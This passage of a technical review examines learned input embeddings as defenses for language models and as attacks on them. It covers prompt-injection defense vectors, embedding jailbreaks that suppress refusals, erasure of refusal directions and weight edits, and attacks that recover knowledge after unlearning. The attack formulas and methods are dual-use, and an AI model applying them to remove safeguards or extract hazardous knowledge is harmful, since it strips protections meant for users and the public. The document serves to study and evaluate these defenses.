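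The vectors were compared with LoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same data and training objective. The table averages results over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. TaskTracker contains 31,000 prewritten injections, and InjecAgent tests whether an injection can make the model call a harmful tool. The win rate compares the model's general helpfulness with that of a version of GPT-4.

| Defense | TaskTracker attacks | InjecAgent attacks | Optimized attacks | Win rate |
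|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 26.6% | 95.2% | 29.8% |
| Five vectors | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.8% | 29.7% |
| LoRA | 0.2% | 1.5% | 38.4% | 29.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.6% | 28.8% | 28.1% |

The five vectors closed almost all of the gap to full fine-tuning on TaskTracker, 82% of it on InjecAgent and 70% on optimized attacks, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

The optimized attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the five vectors and finds an adversarial suffix using gradients computed with them in place. The attack only has to make the model print one particular word, which is an easy goal, but a defense should be able to prevent that too. On Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded 24.6% of the time against the vectors and 17.3% against full fine-tuning, compared with 73.6% and 46.2% on Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning was more robust on average, but still far from secure.

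These results are better evidence for adding a behavior than the results on refusals, because the undefended models showed so little of the behavior. A simple injection written in advance succeeded in 51% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, and a written reminder to ignore instructions in the data didn't reliably help. On both Llama models, a single learned vector reduced the success rate to 1% or less. The models must already have been able to tell the user's instruction from the surrounding data, because one vector could hardly have been enough otherwise. Ordinary prompts didn't get them to use this ability.

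The vectors are also very different from ordinary prompts. The absolute values of their entries sum to about 4,300 on average, compared with 34 for Llama 3.1's token embeddings. Zheng and colleagues' soft prompts, by contrast, stayed so close to the written prompts they started from that converting each vector to its nearest token usually recovered the original text. Useful safety vectors therefore exist both close to ordinary text and far from it. Chen and colleagues got better results from random starting points than from text, which suggests that the best solutions to their problem lie farther from text.

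Two of their other experiments show the limits of this approach, or at least of the training. The first used a stricter objective that also penalizes responses for following the injection. One vector trained this way blocked every test attack on Llama 3.1 but reduced the win rate from 29.1% to 18.7%. The win rate was 26.8% with five vectors, 19.6% with twenty, and 27.5% with LoRA. Too little capacity can't explain why twenty vectors did worse than five, so unstable training is the likelier cause.

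In the second experiment, five vectors came after the input instead of before it, and the win rate fell to 5.1%. This result, too, may reflect poor training, because vectors at the end should in theory have more freedom. Chen and colleagues suggest the win rate fell because vectors at the front can attend to everything that follows, but in these models a position can't attend to later ones.

The defense covers only prompt injection. Chen and colleagues state that it doesn't apply to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

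### Hiding knowledge without deleting it

Developers also use fine-tuning to remove dangerous or private knowledge. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative, "inference-time unlearning", which changes the model's inputs or outputs but not its parameters.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, place a separate classifier in front of the model. When the classifier detects a forbidden topic, the system corrupts the embeddings of the user's prompt, for example by adding noise. All other prompts go through unchanged. The only learned part of the corruption is its strength, which they chose using 100 artificial questions on Zephyr-7B and reused on other models.

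Corrupting the prompts cut Zephyr's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.2% to 24.7%, roughly the level of guessing among four options. Accuracy on hazardous chemistry fell from 48.3% to 26.5%. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed at 58.9% because the classifier let those questions through. RMU, a method that changes the weights, reduced accuracy on biology to 29.7% but left chemistry at 47.1%. It also did more damage to related subjects. When the target was knowledge of law, RMU cut accuracy on jurisprudence from 74.1% to 37.0%, while the corrupted prompts left it unchanged.

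This method depends mainly on the classifier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate classifier could also protect the information by triggering a stock refusal. They corrupt the prompt instead because a model that had never learned the material would give wrong answers rather than stock refusals. In a test with fictional authors, the responses to corrupted prompts were statistically almost indistinguishable from those of a model that had never been trained on the authors' biographies. The original model still contains all the knowledge, but the corrupted prompt prevents it from processing the question properly.

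Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, put a single soft prompt in front of every question, so the model has to distinguish forbidden questions without a separate classifier. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on hazardous and ordinary science questions to give it knowledge to unlearn. They then trained the soft prompt to make the model give an uninformative answer such as "unknown" to hazardous questions and the correct answer to the rest. Their best weight-based method raised the error on hazardous questions while continuing to train on ordinary ones. The table gives accuracy on questions not used in any of the training.

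| Version of the model | Hazardous questions | Ordinary science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 62.7% | 91.8% |
| With soft prompt | 3.2% | 89.7% |
| With best weight-based unlearning | 22.3% | 90.0% |

A model that knew nothing about the hazardous material would get about 25% of these four-option questions right. The soft-prompted model's accuracy of 3.2% means that it recognizes the topic and avoids the available answers, much as a safety-trained model refuses. Bhaila and colleagues count lower accuracy as better, so the soft prompt clearly scores best on their measure. The weight-based method comes closer to the model's behavior before it learned the material, though this alone doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

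The soft prompt was less selective on restaurant and business reviews, where the task was to judge whether each review was positive. It lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 60.2% on the reviews the model was meant to forget, but also from 98.4% to 89.6% on the others. Bhaila and colleagues did not test whether a jailbreak could recover the hidden answers.

### Taking the protection away

Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage that a developer who trusts the data can leave out the five vectors and get the original model back. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave out a safety prompt or skip the per-request search, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a person could bypass their classifier. A provider that serves a model through an API can add the vectors on its own servers, where users can't remove them, but users can still look for text that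 counteracts them.

The same training methods can also weaken safety behavior. Zheng and colleagues warn that swapping the labels for harmful and harmless requests would make DRO reduce refusals. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) trains one soft prompt to safeguard the model and another to make it follow harmful instructions.

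## Removing refusals with learned embeddings

Removing refusals with a learned input is easier than adding them, because the input doesn't have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model already answers harmless requests, so an input that makes it comply with everything is enough.

### Optimizing for a compliant opening

Schwinn and colleagues keep the model's weights frozen and add learned vectors after the request. Let x_i be a harmful request, y_i a short opening that a compliant response might have, and v the learned vectors. The attack looks for the v that minimizes

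−(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, v),

where p is the probability that the frozen model gives to the opening. An individual attack uses one request (N = 1), while a universal attack looks for a single v that works for all N. The objective covers only the opening, so the model itself has to supply the rest of the response. The researchers put no limit on how far v could move from the embeddings of real tokens.

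In the conference version of the study, individual attacks succeeded on every request against Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and two models hardened to resist attacks. Attacks on the smaller models took little more than a second on average, while the text-based attacks they were compared with took at least three minutes. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues also tried attacks with only one learned vector, which succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests for every model.

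These scores depend partly on a lenient definition of success. In the conference version, the researchers checked the model's response at 20 points during each search and counted the attack as a success if any response was harmful. In the preprint, counting repeated attempts raised one success rate from 68.5% to 100%. Counting this way is a reasonable measure of what an attacker can achieve on their own computer, where they can read all the responses and keep the best, but it is a poor way to compare two methods unless both get the same number of tries.

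The models also differ in how much safety training they had before the attack. The appendix lists the pretrained version of Mistral, which had none. Vicuna's responses were not significantly more toxic with the attack than without it. Llama 2 7B is a better test because, without an attack, it gave harmful answers to 0.0% of HarmBench's requests, according to figures in Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

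### The comparison with fine-tuning

Schwinn and colleagues also compared a universal attack on Llama 2 7B with fine-tuning the same model to stop refusing. They tested both on requests that the attack had not used in training. The two versions of the study differ in several ways:

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests used to train the attack | 130 | Half of HarmBench's standard requests |
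| Requests used for testing | The remaining 390 | The other half |
| Judge | Keyword matching | HarmBench's classifier |
| Success of fine-tuning | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Success of the universal attack | 93.6% | 91.6% |

The fine-tuning score is the same in both versions, even though the test requests and the judge changed. Two separate measurements may have agreed to a tenth of a percentage point by chance, or the researchers may have reused the old number. If they reused it, the conference version compares a score from keyword matching with one from a classifier.

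The attack leads by only about 19 of 390 requests in the preprint and about three requests in the conference version, where the test half contains at most 100.

The fine-tuning baseline was also weak. The researchers trained it briefly on 100 conversations from a different dataset, using a memory-saving form of LoRA, whereas they trained the attack on requests from the same collection as the test requests. They could strengthen the baseline by training on a similar number of examples from that collection and trying several training settings.

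According to the appendix of the conference version, Schwinn and colleagues evaluated an attack by having the model generate text after the request, the learned vectors and the target opening. If they supplied the opening themselves, the model had already started on a compliant response, which alone can weaken refusals. A control with the opening but no learned vectors would show how much the vectors contributed to the attack's success. The fine-tuned model would also need the same opening for a fair comparison.

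The quality of the answers is even less certain. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that keyword matching can count nonsense as a success. The classifier reduces this problem, and two other measures offer some reassurance. Llama 2's responses became much more toxic under attack than after fine-tuning, although the toxicity classifier mostly detects explicit language. Attacked models also produced text with lower perplexity, meaning that it was more predictable to a language model, but repetitive text is predictable too. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, or whether forcing a compliant opening makes a model invent more.

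Both versions give the attack's memory advantage as "25%", which could mean that it uses 25% as much memory or 25% less. A large saving is plausible because the optimizer tracks only a few vectors, although the attack and fine-tuning both backpropagate through the whole model. In the preprint, the attack matched fine-tuning in fewer steps but needed more steps than fine-tuning to reach 93.6%.

We can reasonably conclude that a universal attack can match a light fine-tuning run at stopping Llama 2 from refusing. We would need a stronger baseline to claim that it beats fine-tuning in general.

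The vectors seem to have a broad effect. Llama 2 generally declined when Schwinn and colleagues asked it to write jailbreak prompts in ordinary text, but it agreed once universal vectors were in place. When it wrote 200 prompts for each held-out request, the attack succeeded on 43.6% of requests.

Later embedding attacks also have high success rates. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) reports rates of up to 96.43% in tests on six open-weight models. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) outperformed Schwinn and colleagues' method on four models by adjusting the request's own embeddings.

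### A benchmark with better-tuned weight attacks

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning under much more favorable conditions. It ran eight attacks that change the weights and one that learns input vectors on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. The mildest weight attacks fine-tune a model on harmless text, which can weaken refusals by accident. The most severe are usually forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak prompt.

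The main score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. Responses score higher when they are specific and convincing as well as compliant, so incoherent text scores low. For each weight attack on each model, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training configurations. They kept the most harmful result among those that lost no more than 10% of the model's original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

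Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, but the embedding attack had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This reverses the ranking in the earlier study.

Much of the reversal may come from how much hyperparameter tuning each method received. Hossain and colleagues ran the embedding attack with a single configuration from earlier work, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. They therefore compared the best of 40 weight attacks with one untuned embedding attack. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, the embedding attack received more tuning. Neither comparison shows which method would work better with equal tuning.

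The compute figures also seem to conflict, since Schwinn and colleagues found that embedding attacks took less compute than fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned model can answer any number of requests without further training, whereas individual attacks need a new search for each request. A universal attack avoids these repeated searches.

The limit on lost accuracy matters for weight attacks. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B had lost about 41 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. Learned vectors can't do lasting damage of this kind, because removing them restores the original model. They can still make answers worse while in place, which would lower the StrongREJECT score.

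### A few directions that control refusal

A learned vector has only a few thousand numbers, so it can remove refusals about as well as a weight update with millions only if refusals are easy to switch off in the frozen model. Research on the internals of chat models suggests that this is true of many of them.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the internal vector at a particular layer and position near the end of the prompt, and subtracted the averages:

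r = mean for harmful requests − mean for harmless requests.

They computed this difference for many layers and positions and kept the one that best controlled refusals. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, one can erase this direction from an internal vector x by computing

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

For example, if r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (5, 2), then x′ = (0, 2). The models normally refused nearly all harmful requests, but refused far fewer when the researchers erased the direction at every layer and position. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests.

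Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by making a rank-one change to each weight matrix that writes to the internal vectors. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench's requests. Scores on tests of knowledge, science and math barely changed for most models, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation and stereotypes, consistently fell.

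With Llama 2's default system prompt, the same edited model gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of requests. The prompt must have influenced the response through something other than the erased direction, so a single direction can't fully explain refusal, at least in that model.

Later work supports this qualification. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions generally control refusal. They also found directions that are independent in the strict sense that erasing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these independent directions together removed refusals more effectively than erasing Arditi and colleagues' direction.

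Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories and finds that most pairs of directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The simple averaging method still works on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses it to extract directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and checks by steering that they affect refusals.

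Refusal therefore seems to depend on several directions, but very few compared with the number of dimensions in a model's internal vectors (5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B, for example).

### The first words of the response

Refusals also depend heavily on how the response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output. The paper finds that the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training differ most at the start of the response. Making a model without safety training more likely to begin with a refusal phrase made it almost as safe as a safety-trained one. A safety-trained model's protection quickly fails once its response begins with something other than a refusal.

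*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. People usually state a refusal at the start, so the training examples do too. Common training methods penalize a model for moving far from its earlier version, which discourages changes later in the response. Finally, each token depends on those before it, so changing the first few efficiently redirects the rest.

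Schwinn and colleagues' objective targets this weakness because it trains the learned vectors only to make a compliant opening likely. Different safety training might fix the weakness. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow but presents a method that makes the model decide whether to refuse in an assessment it writes before replying.

### How a learned input could switch refusals off

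These findings suggest why embedding attacks succeed, but the explanation is partly inference. The experiments on refusal directions used direct edits and suffixes of ordinary tokens, so they don't show how learned vectors affect those directions.

The attention formula from earlier shows how the effect could arise. Suppose a head's output at some position is t without the learned vectors. With them, the vectors receive a share α of the attention and contribute an average value u. Along the refusal direction, the new output is

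r̂ · t′ = (1 − α)(r̂ · t) + α(r̂ · u).

Suppose the head originally adds 4 units of refusal. If the learned vectors attract 75% of its attention and contribute nothing along r̂, 1 unit remains. If their values instead have a component of −4/3 along r̂, nothing remains. A learned input can therefore weaken a refusal by drawing attention away from the request, pushing in the opposite direction, or both. The formula describes one head whose other inputs stay the same, so it is only a rough approximation for a whole model.

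Arditi and colleagues observed something similar with an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix shifted the attention of the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction from the request to the suffix itself. Activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen for harmless requests, but stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. This evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

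In a more direct test of whether an input can affect a chosen direction, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized suffixes both to produce a compliant opening and to suppress one of their independent refusal directions. The suffixes greatly weakened that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as erasing the direction did. A soft prompt can reproduce any hard prompt of the same length, so learned vectors placed after the request can be at least as effective.

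A universal attack might need little more than a bias, meaning a constant push against refusal that doesn't depend on the request. As a simplified example, suppose a chat model refuses whenever the component along the refusal direction r̂ exceeds 3, and harmful requests score 5 and harmless ones 1. Subtracting 3 from every score gives 2 and −2, so the model answers both kinds of request. Wollschläger and colleagues jailbroke models by subtracting a fixed vector at a single layer. A safety prompt that pushes toward refusal has less room for error, because too strong a push makes the model refuse harmless requests as well.

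The role of the first words is consistent with this. The last layer scores each token by comparing it with the final internal vector, so moving that vector in a suitable direction can raise the score of a compliant first token relative to a refusing one. If the model favors the refusing token by 99 to 1, raising the compliant token's relative score by 7 would give it a probability of about 92%, ignoring all other tokens. After a few such tokens, the model could keep complying because it tends to continue what it has started.

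One could test the explanation by measuring the refusal directions during an embedding attack and then restoring their usual strength. If the model refused again, suppressing those directions would be necessary for the attack. If it still complied, the vectors would have to work another way, perhaps by imitating an instruction the model has learned to obey.

It is more certain that the content of the answers comes from the frozen model, because the universal vectors were trained without the held-out requests and are far too small to contain an answer to every possible question. Nobody checked the answers for accuracy, so the model may have invented parts of them.

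### Suppressing refusals is not undoing safety training

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily restore the model that existed before safety training. A pretrained model continues text, and often continues a request instead of answering it. Hossain and colleagues sorted small samples of responses to harmful prompts by hand. Of ten responses from the base version of Llama 3 8B, three replied directly to the prompt and six continued it. The chat version refused three of ten, but after LoRA tampering it replied directly to all ten, though a direct reply can still be harmless. So even an attack on the weights removed the refusals without restoring the base model's habit of continuing the prompt.

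An attacker may well prefer a tampered chat model to a tampered base model. After malicious tampering, the chat version of Llama 3 8B refused as rarely as the base version, but its harmful answers were slightly more specific and convincing. The difference was larger for the models with 1 billion parameters, where the chat version scored 0.74 on average and the base version 0.57. These chat models lost their refusals but kept what they had learned about following instructions, which made them more useful for harm. This isn't a general rule, since the Qwen3 chat versions scored lower than the base versions.

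These results also make it harder to judge an attack by how far it closes the gap between a chat model and its base model. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.33 and the chat version 0.65, probably because the base model followed instructions poorly. An attack that made the chat version more harmful would therefore move its score further from the base model's. For the same reason, the share of requests on which a universal attack succeeds, such as 91.6%, does not measure how much safety training it has undone.

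Some internal effects of training may also persist when refusals disappear. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. Under some jailbreaks, the model complied but still represented the request as harmful.

Embedding attacks may remove even less of newer safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers as well as refusals, so a response can open compliantly and still leave out the dangerous details. We don't yet know whether a learned input could override that behavior as easily as it overrides refusals, because the embedding attack experiments used models that had mainly learned to refuse.

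A direct test of whether the attack restores a model's earlier behavior would compare the attacked model with the version from before safety training, using harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests. Both their refusals and their next-token probabilities throughout the response would have to match. The nearest example so far is Nordby's attempt to reverse TinyLlama's chat training, which only partly succeeded.

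## Recovering knowledge that unlearning was meant to delete

When an attack removes a model's refusal, the model may still invent its answer. Unlearning experiments allow a sharper test because researchers can ask about facts with known answers. If an unlearned model gets a question wrong without a learned vector but right with one, the correct answer must come from either the model's weights or the vector.

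A neutral training target largely rules out the vector as the source of a recovered answer. Suppose the question asks for the name of Harry Potter's godfather, and the optimizer only makes the model more likely to start with "Yes, the name is". The vector could store a name, since its 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each hold 65,536 bits, but the training target contains no information about which name is right. A correct answer therefore suggests that the knowledge is in the frozen weights, unless it is a lucky guess.

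### Fifty-five questions about Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues ran this test on a version of Llama 2 7B that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, plus openings that didn't give the answers away, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. A response counted as correct if it contained the right keyword.

The original model got 19 questions right, the unlearned model 2, and the unlearned model under the best embedding attack 17. The attack therefore closed (30.9 − 3.6) / (34.5 − 3.6), or about 88%, of the gap. But the scores come from very different numbers of attempts:

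| Model and method | Attempts per question | Correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 34.5% | 100% |
| Unlearned | 1 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Unlearned, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% | 78% |
| Unlearned, learned vectors, last layer only | 20 or 100 | 25.5% | 71% |
| Unlearned, learned vectors, all layers | 20 or 100, times 32 layers | 30.9% | 88% |
| Unlearned, learned vectors and sampling | Many | 38.2% | 112% |

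The attack counted as successful on a question if the right answer appeared in any attempt. The main text gives 20 attempts, while the appendix describes checking the output after each of 100 optimization steps. The best attack also decoded text from all 32 layers, not just the last, which makes between 640 and 3,200 texts per question. With the last layer alone, the preprint by Schwinn and colleagues reports a success rate of 25.5%, slightly lower than they got by drawing 100 random responses per question with no learned vectors.

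The 112% in the last row shows that the baseline is too low. The original model would surely have answered more questions with 100 attempts, and 34.5% already looks low for a set that includes questions as easy as Hermione's last name.

There is still good evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. The sampling result supports this, since a model with no knowledge of the books would be unlikely to produce names like Sirius Black or Hogsmeade in 100 tries. The pattern of attack scores also suggests that the vectors weren't supplying the answers. If they were, longer inputs and inputs tailored to one question should have worked better. Instead, a universal attack with 20 vectors scored 25.5%, compared with 30.9% for one or five vectors, and attacks on individual questions did worse than universal ones. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the vectors produce the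 target opening at the expense of what follows. With a universal attack trained on a quarter of the questions, the model answered 12 of the other 42 correctly (28.6%).

The vectors' own contribution is less certain. As in the experiments on refusals, the model continued from the target opening, and there was no control with the opening alone. Some of the unlearned model's ordinary responses were blank lines or stray code, so part of the improvement may come from getting it to attempt an answer. Keyword scoring was also lenient. One attacked response first gave an emoji as the name of the three-headed dog, then "Fluffy".

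### Word overlap with the right answer

The second test used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the whole set and then used two methods to unlearn 1% of it. They measured word overlap between the responses and the reference answers with ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1. The attack used the same neutral target phrase for every question. The unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 with ordinary prompts and between 0.49 and 0.54 under attack.

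Overlap is weak evidence that a particular fact was recovered. If the reference answer is "Her father was a civil engineer", the response "Her father was a marine biologist" shares four of six words and scores 0.67. A vector that only gets the model to answer in a full sentence could raise the score considerably. The paper also defines the score as the minimum over several responses, which is an odd choice for measuring a worst-case leak and may be a mistake for the maximum. Interpreting the increase would require scores from the same attack on the fine-tuned model before unlearning and on a Llama 2 never trained on data about the authors.

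Schwinn and colleagues also tried to extract pretraining data from Llama 3 8B. They trained a universal attack on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book and tested it on 100 others. The output's overlap with the true next sentence rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The training targets came from the book itself, so the vectors may encode its style and recurring names.

### Targets that contain the answer

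If vectors are trained to make a model produce a specific answer, their success reveals almost nothing about whether the weights contain that answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this on the same TOFU questions by counting how many learned vectors it took to make Llama 2 produce the reference answer. The average was 2.95 for the model fine-tuned on the fictional authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning, and 3.07 for the model that had never been trained on them. None of the differences was statistically significant.

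A single vector could even make a model output 150 random characters. With 94 possible characters at each position, such a string contains about 980 bits, only 1.5% of what a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can store.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are too powerful to audit unlearning, which is right for attacks that target the answer itself. They say they modeled their attack partly on Schwinn and colleagues' method, but that method avoids this problem by using neutral targets.

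Optimized text can also raise scores without recovering anything. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) optimized a text prefix on a fine-tuned model using seven questions from WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of knowledge related to biological threats. The prefix raised a base model's accuracy on the whole test from 39.9% to 53.8%. The paper takes this as evidence that the prefix injected knowledge, since 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. But the test has over 1,000 questions, and seven of them can hardly supply answers to the rest. The prefix may instead have made the model better at multiple-choice tests.

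Meaningless text is a useful control because it shouldn't contain hints. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) describes a model trained to behave as if it had never learned the material. Adding meaningless text in another language to the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 57.3%, so it must still have had much of the knowledge.

### Brief fine-tuning recovers more

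*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison of inputs with weight updates. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, then tried to restore its score on WMDP-Bio with five text attacks and six "tampering" attacks. The tampering attacks included learned embeddings, changes to the internal vectors at a later layer, and several kinds of fine-tuning. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give 25%. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

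| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Gap closed by text | Gap closed by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 4% | 93% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 18% | 84% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% |
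| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 3% | 85% |

The tampering columns probably reflect fine-tuning more than learned embeddings, because Che and colleagues found fine-tuning especially effective. The better of their LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of 65 models, and matched or beat a separate, proprietary text attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

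Their embedding attack also differed from the one in the Harry Potter test. It made limited changes to the embeddings of a standard instruction in front of each question, and it trained on the correct answers to 64 other questions. Because it used the same changes for every question, it couldn't force each answer, but it could have improved the model's test-taking. Text attacks raised even the score of the original model, which had no deleted knowledge to recover, from 70% to 75%.

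Tamper attack resistance was the only method that largely withstood fine-tuning, but it also cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

A single training step gives the clearest evidence that the other models still had the knowledge. Using 64 passages of biology text from a set without hazardous material, one step of full fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text could hardly have taught the models the answers. (The longer attacks are harder to interpret. The main text says that all fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists runs of 50 steps on 400 examples.)

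Even training on unrelated data can bring back unlearned knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted facts to 0%, but fine-tuning on general instructions restored some of that accuracy for most of the unlearning methods tested.

Changing a model's internal vectors can recover unlearned knowledge as well as fine-tuning can. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that Łucki and colleagues (2024) erased certain directions from a model's internal vectors, much as others have done with refusal. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much knowledge remains in a model's internal vectors. The estimate correlated with the success of later attacks, at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for erasing directions.

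### Testing on facts the attacker doesn't have

Fine-tuning a model on deleted material can teach it that material again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) separates relearning from recovery by splitting the deleted facts into two sets. The attacker fine-tunes the model on the first set, then asks it questions about the second, which can't be guessed from the first. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

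This 88% measures something different from the 88% in the Harry Potter test. For example, if a model scored 70% originally and 25% after unlearning, recovering 88% of its original accuracy would bring it to 61.6%, which closes 81% of the gap. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when models learned the facts during an extra round of fine-tuning, as with TOFU, than during pretraining.

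*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same kind of split to evaluate a newer method. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that neither its own method nor the earlier ones it tested could withstand fine-tuning, though a provider that controls the weights can reapply the unlearning update with little compute.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports better results for a system that changes the model's internal vectors when it detects a forbidden topic. After prompt attacks or further fine-tuning, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions stayed at or below 0.25%. Random guessing would score about 25% if the questions had their usual four options, so the system was probably hiding the knowledge without deleting it, as soft prompts for unlearning also do. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), the quality of soft-prompt unlearning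 fell to almost zero as the amount to forget grew.

### Models that never learned the material

Attacking a model trained without the material shows what the attack can do when there is nothing to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

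Models trained without material on biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of that material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on their knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the internal vectors for harmful topics.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models by optimizing changes to their internal vectors at several layers, training a universal attack on 32 questions that weren't in the test. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even though the filtered models had seen little or none of the material. It failed when the models had to rate each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the attack taught general tricks for multiple-choice tests. One such trick, always choosing the longest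 answer, scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. The researchers had already dropped questions from their multiple-choice test that three other models could guess from the options alone.

This casts some doubt on modest gains from learned inputs in other multiple-choice studies. It matters less for Harry Potter, where the model has to produce a name. Guessing would be an even bigger problem on four-option questions if the best of several attempts counted, since four independent random guesses include the right answer 68% of the time.

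The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though they hadn't learned that information. An input can therefore raise a score by supplying knowledge as well as by recovering it. The large prefixes that hold whole documents also supply knowledge, through learned vectors instead of text.

One could combine these controls in a single measure by running the same attack, with the same number of attempts, on three models:

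share recovered = (unlearned − never trained) / (original − never trained).

Suppose that, under attack, the unlearned model scores 31%, a model that never learned the material scores 9%, and the model before unlearning scores 53%. The share recovered is then (31 − 9)/(53 − 9), or 50%. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses a simpler measure, which subtracts the unlearned model's score without the attack from its score with it. That subtraction alone doesn't separate recovered knowledge from better test-taking, although the benchmark does keep the data used to build an attack separate from the test data. TOFU would suit the three-model comparison because any model that hasn't trained on its fictional authors can serve as the control.

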